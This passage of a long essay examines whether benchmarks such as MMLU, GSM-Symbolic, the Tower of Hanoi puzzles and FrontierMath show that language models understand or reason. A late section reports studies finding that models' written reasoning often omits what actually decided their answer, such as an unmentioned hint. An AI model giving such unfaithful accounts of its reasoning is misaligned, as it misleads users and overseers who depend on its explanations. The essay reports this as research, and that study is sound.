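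So OpenAI could fairly say that Astra had saturated the benchmark, as long as it named the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra could still gain 37 points. Neither figure shows that Astra has general intelligence in any of the senses above. The games don't test general knowledge or hearing, which make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total, and nobody plays them for a living. According to the newspaper Expansión, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still disputed on 7 September that Astra was AGI.

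ARC-AGI-3 was better evidence against general intelligence in machines than for it. While people could solve every game and the best machine solved almost none, anyone who claimed that machines had general intelligence had to explain why they failed at something so easy. A score of 99.9% removes that objection without proving the claim. In December 2024, Chollet said that passing the first version of the benchmark would not amount to AGI. He said we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion is close to what many people mean by "general", and it is hard to satisfy with a trick. But it isn't exact, because no number of failed attempts to create such a task would show that it was impossible, and a solved benchmark only adds one more failed attempt.

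## Whether "understanding" benchmarks answer the question

Two benchmarks released years before ARC-AGI-3 have "understanding" in their names. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), from 2018, averages a system's scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 the best models outscored the people tested for comparison. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) followed in 2020, with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law.

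### What a high score consists of

One question of this kind asks how two people are related if they share great-grandparents but not grandparents. The options are first cousins, second cousins, first cousins once removed and third cousins. A model gets a point for picking second cousins, and its score is the percentage of available points it earns.

GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Guessing every answer gives about 25%, so the score slightly overstates what a model knows if it guesses when unsure. If GPT-4 knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.864, and k is about 0.82. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, later scored 90.9% on a revised version of the test, which leaves little room to rank the best systems.

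If we read the name "Massive Multitask Language Understanding" (MMLU) literally, the benchmark's score implies an explicatum: a system understands language to the extent that it picks the listed answers to exam questions in 57 subjects. This isn't very similar to the ordinary concept, since plenty of people would fail the questions on professional law and nobody concludes that they don't understand language. The score works better as an explicatum of understanding those *subjects*, at least for people, because a person who does well on the law questions usually understands some law. But Block's machine with stored replies would get full marks, and most people deny that it understands anything.

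MMLU's scoring rule is exact, although a model's average score doesn't show whether its results in law and physics are very different. Fruitfulness is harder to judge. A score on a random sample of exam questions lets us predict the score on another sample from the same source. People who quote MMLU scores usually want to infer more, such as that the model can explain a family tree to someone who finds it confusing.

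### Inferring understanding from a few answers

We make this kind of inference about people all the time. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why it works in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the usual mistakes.

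To state this exactly, they let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of strings S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

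Suppose people only ever have three ideas of a haiku: the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and "any poem with three lines". Only a person with the correct idea will reject a poem of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, so this one poem is a keystone. Now suppose a machine rejects that poem but also rejects every genuine haiku that mentions the sea. It passes our test with the wrong concept, because no human makes this mistake and so nobody thought to test for it.

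Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. Exams written for people are guaranteed to test a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

To find out whether they do, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They took a correct definition as the keystone, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then asked the models to judge whether examples fitted a concept, to write an example under certain constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. These are the failure rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly:

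| Model | Judging examples | Writing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published rate for judging examples is 0.55, twice the figure here, because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing would give a rate of 1. It does not mean that the models were wrong more than half the time.

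A bigger weakness is that no group of people took the same test. Some of the tasks require more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which one player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with a stated probability, which takes algebra as well as an understanding of equilibrium. Similarly, plenty of people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet couldn't write one in iambic pentameter that contains the word "gravity". Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude failed none of those on psychological biases.

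Other failures are harder to excuse. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognised that it didn't rhyme. To measure such inconsistency, the researchers had nine models write examples and counterexamples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own example fitted. GPT-4o's answers conflicted with its examples 32% of the time, and o3-mini's only 1.5%. This comparison doesn't depend on how well people would do, but it measures consistency and not correctness, so a model that always wrote 5-8-5 haikus and accepted them would score perfectly.

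The researchers also tried a version based on MMLU. When a model answered a question correctly, they had it write related questions, answer them, and mark both its own answers and versions of them with a deliberate error. After the question about great-grandparents, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, then marked its own answer wrong. Models gave the wrong mark about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call their rescaled figure, 0.62, a lower bound on potemkins, on the grounds that a model that marks a correct answer wrong has also misunderstood something. That standard seems too strict, because teachers who understand a subject sometimes miss a subtle error when they have a lot of marking to do.

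A definition alone may be too weak a test of understanding, even for people. We wouldn't trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until she has used it a few times. The researchers similarly required models to judge several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on ten further examples. So for these models, a good definition was poor evidence that they could use a concept. We don't know how much better evidence it would have been for people.

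### Newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They replaced the 32 concepts with 400 puzzles from the first version of Chollet's benchmark, so their results don't show whether current models still struggle with sonnets. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

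In the usual test, a model applies the puzzle's rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to write a program for the rule, sort five pairs of grids into valid and invalid, invent a new valid pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from the second grid of a pair to a possible first grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles on the usual test, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. The ranking also changed, with Kimi K2.5 solving fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 on the usual test (63.4% against 72.9%) but passing all five extra tasks nearly twice as often (38.6% against 20.6%).

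Part of the drop occurs because more tasks give a model more chances to fail. A model that passes each of five unrelated tasks 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it five more times, using either five different tasks or one task repeated. The different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, modestly more than the 20.2% for the repeated task.

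They also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program and then made a mistake in another task, the mistake agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. This is less striking because a wrong answer must conflict with the program if the program is right. The figure does show that most of the mistakes didn't come from following a slightly wrong rule. But the models did each task in a fresh conversation, without seeing their program, and again we have no measure of how often people would pass all five.

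A model that gives a correct definition may still not know what the definition has to include. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes models judging definitions that researchers had made false through subtle changes. For example, the researchers removed the words "in a primary element" from the end of a definition of a standby component that takes over after a failure in a primary element. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. Sometimes a model noticed the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers admit that people would find some of these changes hard to spot.

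### Translating into languages that nobody speaks

These studies look for failures behind good scores. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for successes that a crude account of language models can't explain. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021. The 2026 paper aims to refute a strong version of the idea, that models only reproduce superficial patterns such as which words tend to follow which.

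It is hard to test this on ordinary text, because the usual continuation of a sentence is also, as a rule, the one that makes sense. The researchers therefore described invented languages in which a correct sentence would look very unlike anything in a model's training data. They gave no sample sentences. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without "thinking", meaning that it writes out intermediate steps. Each version answered each task 50 times. The tasks were of three kinds:

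| Task | What it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story in a language built from letter pairs that are rare in English | Copying odd letters from the prompt | Most models used the pairs far more when told to than when they had merely seen them |
| Give every verb a second, irrelevant verb ending in *-qw* | Choosing words that usually go together | All models chose less closely related verbs when told that the two should be unrelated |
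| Translate between invented systems under 15 or more rules | Imitating the general look of a strange language | All models beat random strings on the easier version, but only some did on the harder one |

The first task includes a control condition in which the prompt listed the rare letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. Those pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output, compared with 56.6% when the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language. GPT-4o therefore wasn't just repeating what it had seen. Llama's results in the two conditions didn't differ reliably.

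In the easier translation task, *-qw* marks the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, which marks the past with *-jx*. A model that copies the ending turns "she slept" into "she will sleep". In the harder version, the answer also can't use any characters from the prompt, so "two" has to become "2". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, Qwen with thinking had a median of 0.65 and sometimes scored 1. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Without thinking, Qwen scored no higher than GPT-4o, so the question "Does Qwen understand these rules?" is incomplete unless it specifies whether Qwen may write out its steps.

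The researchers searched eight collections of training text for 19 phrases from their tasks and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, which makes memorised answers unlikely though not impossible. The evidence supports their modest conclusion that some models sometimes act on the meaning of an instruction when surface patterns favour a different response. They do not claim that models reason, or that they understand as people do.

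Their view of existing benchmarks is more debatable. They point out that GPT-4, Llama and OLMo scored 86.4%, 79.5% and 77.3% on MMLU, yet GPT-4o did poorly on the harder translation task and the other two showed no sign of following its rules. They reject the objection that the translation tasks measure something else, because they think most of what people call reasoning involves acting on meaning. They conclude that many benchmarks don't show that a system needs the named ability to succeed.

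That conclusion is probably right, but the low scores are weak evidence for it. A good lawyer might also do badly on a translation with 17 unfamiliar rules, and we wouldn't conclude that her law exams had measured nothing. The design of the tasks is better evidence. The familiar answer to an MMLU question seldom differs from the correct one, so we can't infer from a right answer whether the model chose it because it was familiar or because it was correct.

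### Whether success on enough tasks is understanding

Some people think this is asking too much, and that if a system succeeds on enough varied tasks, there is nothing further for "understanding" to mean. *Understanding Understanding* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote in 2022 that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* drops the question of "real" understanding and asks when people can reasonably think of a model as something that understands, partly to predict what it will do.

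This view has considerable merit because it gives people something to check, and accepting it doesn't require endorsing MMLU. *Understanding Understanding* itself requires us to state the scope of the questions and lets a system answer "I don't know". MMLU gives no credit for that answer, so a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it doesn't know.

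If Mancoridis and colleagues are right, how many tasks are enough depends on the ways a system can go wrong. We know roughly how people go wrong because we have marked their work for centuries. For a model, we have to either test many more cases or find out something about how it works. Claims about how it works are also falsifiable, since we can open a program and see whether it uses a formula or a table.

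### Whether ordinary evidence is enough

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think benchmarks are the wrong place to start. We don't set one another exams to find out whether we understand English. We talk, and it's obvious. Their argument has two premises:

1. When we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it.
2. Mental features come in networks. Whatever understands English questions knows what the words mean, whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, and whatever knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, so there are intentions and goals as well.

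They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They treat behaviour as evidence of understanding, whereas the repaired Turing test defined understanding as behaviour, so examples like Block's machine are not a problem for their view. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he could be innocent, but this bare possibility shouldn't make us less confident that he did it. They also deny that mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children make bizarre mistakes and nobody doubts that children think.

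Their reply to anyone who rejects the first premise is that people are extremely good at detecting minds. We almost never mistake a refrigerator for something that thinks, or a person for an object. ELIZA fooled some people, but only briefly. They would estimate that we are right well over 99% of the time.

But we earned this record on people, animals and refrigerators. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so nobody could check whether we were detecting understanding or only fluent language. Cappelen and Dever see the problem and answer that we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in fiction. But our willingness to do so doesn't show that we would be right. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect assumptions drawn from human beings.

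ChatGPT also differs from Jones. We don't expect to find innocent people holding knives over corpses, but a model trained on human writing will probably sound as if it understands whether or not it does. This doesn't show that the first premise is false, but it makes fluent conversation weaker evidence of understanding than it would be from a human stranger.

The potemkin results bear on the second premise. Cappelen and Dever are right that failing to write a sonnet doesn't prove that a model has no mind. But their network lets us infer one ability from another, and in the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, the ability to define a concept was an unreliable sign of the ability to use it. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the models' understanding is patchy. That may be the most accurate description, but it is much less help in predicting what a model will do next.

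### Whether outputs can show a mind

Others think no test of outputs could settle whether there is a mind behind them. John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in it by following a rulebook. His answers might be perfect even though he understood none of them. Cappelen and Dever give the same reply to this as to Block, and add that a sceptic has to name something the man lacks and then show that language models lack it too.

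This is a good reply if the question is about knowledge or belief. But Cappelen and Dever deliberately leave consciousness out of their book, partly because they doubt that the word refers to a single thing. So even the boldest defence of machine understanding leaves open whether a model feels anything, and a benchmark score can't settle that. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and if they are right, more benchmark scores won't end it.

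### What a score tells the people who ask

MMLU fully answers a question about performance only if the question is how well a model will do on more exam questions of the same kind. It gives the hotel manager a partial answer, because a model that fails at school geography may well mishandle his guests, but a high score doesn't show that it can follow an angry message in colloquial Portuguese. He would learn more by testing the model on 59 of his own guests' questions.

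The mathematics teacher wants to know how an app reaches its answers. She learns almost nothing about this from MMLU, because recalled and calculated answers earn the same point. Tests like those of Zimmerman and colleagues give her part of the answer by ruling out one crude process for some models, but they don't identify the process those models use.

The widower asked whether his companion app feels anything. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that it has beliefs, and its beliefs about bereavement are correct, that doesn't answer his question.

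A score on medical questions gives the patient part of an answer about trust. She can learn from it roughly how often a model picks the wrong option, but not whether it is wrong about her, or who is to blame if it is. She may test the app by asking it to explain what ferritin is. A clear explanation would be reassuring from a doctor, but from a model it is weaker evidence that the app will read her result correctly, because the models in the potemkin study often explained a concept well and then misapplied it.

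People who report such results can avoid most of these misunderstandings by saying what the model did. Take the claim "GPT-4o understands the basic concepts of game theory". The potemkin study supports this instead:

In tests that Mancoridis and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4o correctly defined nine concepts from game theory. About three-quarters of the time, it correctly judged whether an example fitted a concept, where guessing would be right half the time. It edited examples as instructed about 64% of the time, and it constructed a new example to a given specification for two of the nine concepts.

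## Whether "reasoning" benchmarks answer the question

Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, compared with 5.7% for writing code. Since 2021, researchers have measured it by whether models solve school mathematics problems, whether the answers stay right when the problems change slightly, whether models can finish long puzzles, and most recently whether they can prove new theorems. Each test gives "reasoning" a different explicatum.

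### Right answers and steady answers

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Bean and colleagues describe its target as "multi-step mathematical reasoning", and a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the listed one. On this definition, a system reasons to the extent that it gets such problems right. As with MMLU, the definition leaves out how the system got its answers, so copied answers would earn full marks.

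Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tried to design a test that models couldn't pass by copying. They define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent takes logical steps towards a "novel" goal, so reciting a remembered solution doesn't count. They turned 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made some versions with extra conditions and others with a remark irrelevant to the answer.

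In one of these altered problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

These are the scores for five of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
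|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the best models' scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues also concede that the drop from the original problems is not statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues. The irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by about 19 points for o1-preview, about 32 for GPT-4o and 67 for Phi-3-mini. Several models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the remark, though a few weaker ones improved a lot.

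Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models match problems to patterns in their training data, where nearly every number in a problem matters. That would explain why the models subtracted the five kiwis. But schoolchildren also learn that every number in a word problem is there for a reason, and some of them would subtract the five too. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a change of names wouldn't confuse a pupil who really understood the mathematics, but they expect this rather than having measured it. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that these models' success on GSM8K depended on the usual form of the problems. It is weaker evidence that they weren't reasoning, since someone who wrongly thinks the teacher wants the five subtracted can still reason from that mistake to 185.

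Here the explicatum is steadiness, meaning that a system reasons to the extent that it stays accurate when irrelevant details of a problem change. This is closer to the ordinary concept, because we expect a person who has worked something out to cope with different numbers. It still leaves out the process that Mirzadeh and colleagues include in their own definition. A spreadsheet formula gives correct results for different numbers, but nobody says that it reasons. An old problem with new numbers is also hardly a novel goal.

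All these models are now old, so the table doesn't show how a model released in 2026 would do on the kiwis.

### Long puzzles

An overlapping team at Apple published the next test in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had noticed something odd about AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse, which suggests that the models had met some of the 2024 problems in training. The researchers turned to puzzles, whose difficulty they could adjust by changing one number, N:

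- **Tower of Hanoi.** The solver moves a stack of N disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** N red and N blue checkers change sides along a line with one empty space, in at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a boat with k seats. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
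- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges N blocks into given stacks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a pair of DeepSeek models with and without written thinking, and tested a few other models. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without written thinking did as well or better. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. In River Crossing, most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which take 11 moves.

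As the thinking models approached collapse, they also wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely improved their results, even though they then only had to follow it.

### Which replies stand

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the experiments. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One objection is that the models reached their limit of 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces one by one. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. The objection is therefore right about towers above 12 disks, which Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped, but it doesn't apply to eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens.

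Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short to save space. Some do write that they are stopping to avoid a long list. But brevity alone doesn't explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first one typically came at about move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked this another way by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each request starting where the last had ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with four or more disks and often repeating the same cycles of legal moves.

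Lawsen's objection about River Crossing is correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and the original study marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, adding that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. That was true of the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It did badly with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat.

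It also reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat, but this requires only one simple strategy. Every actor stays with his own agent, two pairs cross, and one pair brings the boat back. Repeating this gets all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings. N is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, although Lawsen ran too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who complains about doing integrals by hand when software can do them. Which side is right depends on what the test is meant to measure, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. A correct program shows that the model can state the method, which it may have memorised because the puzzle is so famous, while a correct list of 32,767 moves would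 show that it can follow the method without error.

### Slips or a failure to reason

Why do models slip, even with the method in front of them? Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, think that small errors build up in a model's attention (its weighing of earlier tokens) until one of them tips it into writing a wrong token. They derive a formula for the accuracy a on a repetitive task of length c:

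a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number r is a small noise rate, and q is roughly the number of directions in which an answer can go wrong. If q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. The model is doing the same thing at move 200 as at move 50, with more accumulated error, although the drop looks like a collapse on a graph.

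They tested the formula on eight tasks with two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and gave the models a rule that determines every move. Accuracy fell in the way Shojaee and colleagues had found, and the formula fitted the decline well.

A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and worked only when the researchers made the model follow a set procedure. The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models. Still, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number, and this corrected a problem that their account predicts. With the labels, Flash multiplied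 more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them.

If the replies to the Apple result are right, the collapse doesn't mark a size at which models stop reasoning. The explicatum in these experiments is the degree to which a system can write out faultless solutions as a puzzle grows. This leaves out finding the method, which is most of what we admire in someone who solves the Tower of Hanoi for the first time. It also demands stamina that the ordinary concept doesn't. We would still say that a woman who worked out the rule but slipped at move 140 could reason, and a ten-line program that never slips isn't reasoning at all. But we would expect her to notice at some point that a large disk was sitting on a small one. The models often didn't recover from their mistakes, and none of the replies refutes that finding.

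### New mathematics

By the autumn of 2026, models had clearly moved beyond school mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI system had solved. It also reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

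The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 has 43, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The improvement is far too large for these changes to explain. But as with GSM8K, a program checks the final answer and nobody marks the working, so FrontierMath has the same explicatum as in 2021, with much harder problems.

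Proofs are different because the reasoning is itself the answer. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that they include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, and that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. By 7 October outside mathematicians had had one day to read the manuscripts, so those results are still only claims.

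A Lean proof is much better evidence, though it needs one human check that Carnap would have recognised. Somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean's exact terms, and a person has to check that the translation means what mathematicians meant, because Lean can't. If the translation is wrong, even a flawless proof establishes a different statement. A Lean proof also can't establish that a result is new, or how many failed attempts the model made for each success.

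On this explicatum, a system reasons if it can prove something that nobody had proved before. This test meets the demand for a novel goal better than any of the earlier ones, and makes it very hard to maintain that a system that passes only repeats solutions it has seen. But it leaves out nearly everything that ordinary people do when they reason, such as working out who must have left the gate open, and most of them will never prove a theorem.

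A new proof from a language model doesn't settle whether the process that produced it was reasoning. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check a very large number of cases. The proof was new and needed the machine, but people credited Appel and Haken with the reasoning. To know whether a language model deserves more credit than that computer, we have to know something about how it found its proof.

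### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The mathematics teacher who wants to know whether a homework app works things out can start with the model's written reasoning. Before she treats those steps as a record of how it got its answer, she needs to know whether writing them affects the answer and whether they include what decided it.

Sometimes the steps clearly matter. In the kiwi problem, o1-mini wrote 88 − 5 = 83 and then added 83 to the other days' totals, so the mistake appears in its working. Shojaee and colleagues extracted the intermediate solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the model tried wrong solutions first and usually reached the right one late, as we would expect if it was searching.

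*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary "instruct" models on six benchmarks. On those that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often. On two others, recovery rates were similar, but the thinking models made logical failures in 32–45% of cases, compared with 53–55% for the instruct models. When there was no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time, so the thinking models' advantage seems to lie in avoiding and correcting mistakes. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruct models recovered more often and scored higher.

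At other times, much of the written reasoning makes no difference to accuracy. The newest evidence comes from *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026), in which researchers asked six models for an answer at successive points in their reasoning. Anyone can download these models, which include GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3. They wrote an average of 8,281 tokens of reasoning and got 71.78% of the answers right. Early on, another step was more likely to raise accuracy than to lower it, but most later steps left it unchanged, and the models wrote a good deal more after their accuracy had peaked.

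The late steps may be genuine checking even if they rarely change the answer, since a person who checks a sum usually gets the same answer too.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is more troubling for the teacher. It tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with and without written reasoning. In both modes, when all four models judged how far to trust a source, they responded to whether its methods sounded respectable and overlooked numbers that made no sense. The paper concludes that the flaw is there before the reasoning begins and that the reasoning doesn't correct it. Such a model's careful discussion of a source may therefore give reasons for a verdict it would have reached anyway.

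None of these experiments shows directly whether the written steps leave out what decided the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a statement that a professor favours option B. They then take the cases where the hint changes the model's answer to B and check whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. Yanda Chen and colleagues used this design in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) and found that models often didn't mention the hint.

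Another approach is to alter a step and let the model continue. Suppose we change o1-mini's 88 kiwis to 98. If it then subtracts five and answers 195, it is using the written step. If it still answers 185, that step did not affect its answer.

People also misreport their reasons. A juror who sincerely cites the fingerprints may have made up his mind when he saw the defendant's tattoos, but we don't conclude that he can't reason. So an inaccurate account doesn't prove that a model can't reason. The inaccuracy still matters to the teacher, because her pupils will learn from the explanation.

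### Who moved the standard

Defenders of language models complain that critics raise the standard whenever a model passes a test, moving from school problems to school problems with distractions, and then to puzzles with hundreds of moves. Critics can answer that each test replaced the original question with an easier one, so passing it never settled the original question.

The Apple researchers have a fair defence against the complaint, because their 2024 definition of reasoning already covered applying known steps to larger problems. They didn't add that requirement after models had passed the earlier test. But the definition also requires a novel goal, and the Tower of Hanoi is an old puzzle with a published solution, so in that respect their second test was easier than their standard required. Lawsen also changed the test, by asking for a program when models couldn't list the moves.

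Freiesleben gives critics another defence. In the theory of human abilities he starts from, reasoning includes both deduction and planning a search, so a critic who switches from word problems to puzzles may be testing another part of the same ability. If the results conflict with the theory, it is easier to decide which to revise when people have written down their expectations.

The fourth step of the five-step test is for cases like this. Someone who took GPT-4o's 95% on GSM8K to mean that it could handle any school word problem was relying on an inference, and the kiwi problem showed that the inference was bad. Asking for more after that isn't raising the standard. Suppose instead that a critic says she will count a model as reasoning when it ignores irrelevant remarks as reliably as a good twelve-year-old. If a model does so and she then asks for a new theorem, she has raised the standard,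 unless she can name something she expected to follow from the first result that turned out false.

So we can tell the two apart if critics and defenders each publish their lists before the next model appears. The teacher's list might say that if the app reasons:

- it will solve a problem again when she changes the numbers;
- it will ignore facts that don't matter;
- it will usually notice when a step has gone wrong;
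- its explanation will include whatever decided the answer.

The best models of 2024 already satisfied the first of these fairly well and failed the second. The third holds for some tasks and some models. The evidence so far is against relying on the fourth. Even an impressive new theorem is little evidence about any of them.

Researchers would need unpublished problems, and they should give the same problems to pupils, since otherwise we can't tell whether a model's mistakes are worse than a child's. They should also alter some of the model's steps to see whether its answers change accordingly. If a model does as well as the pupils on everything on both lists and a critic still denies that it reasons, she has to say what else she expected. She may have been asking whether there is a mind behind the answers, which none of these tests could show.

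Until somebody does this, writers can at least report the result instead of the word. Take the claim "GPT-6 Astra reasons like a research mathematician". The FrontierMath score supports this instead:

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 very hard mathematics problems in the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. The score counts correct final answers. Nobody marked the model's working, and the model didn't have to choose a problem worth solving or write a proof.
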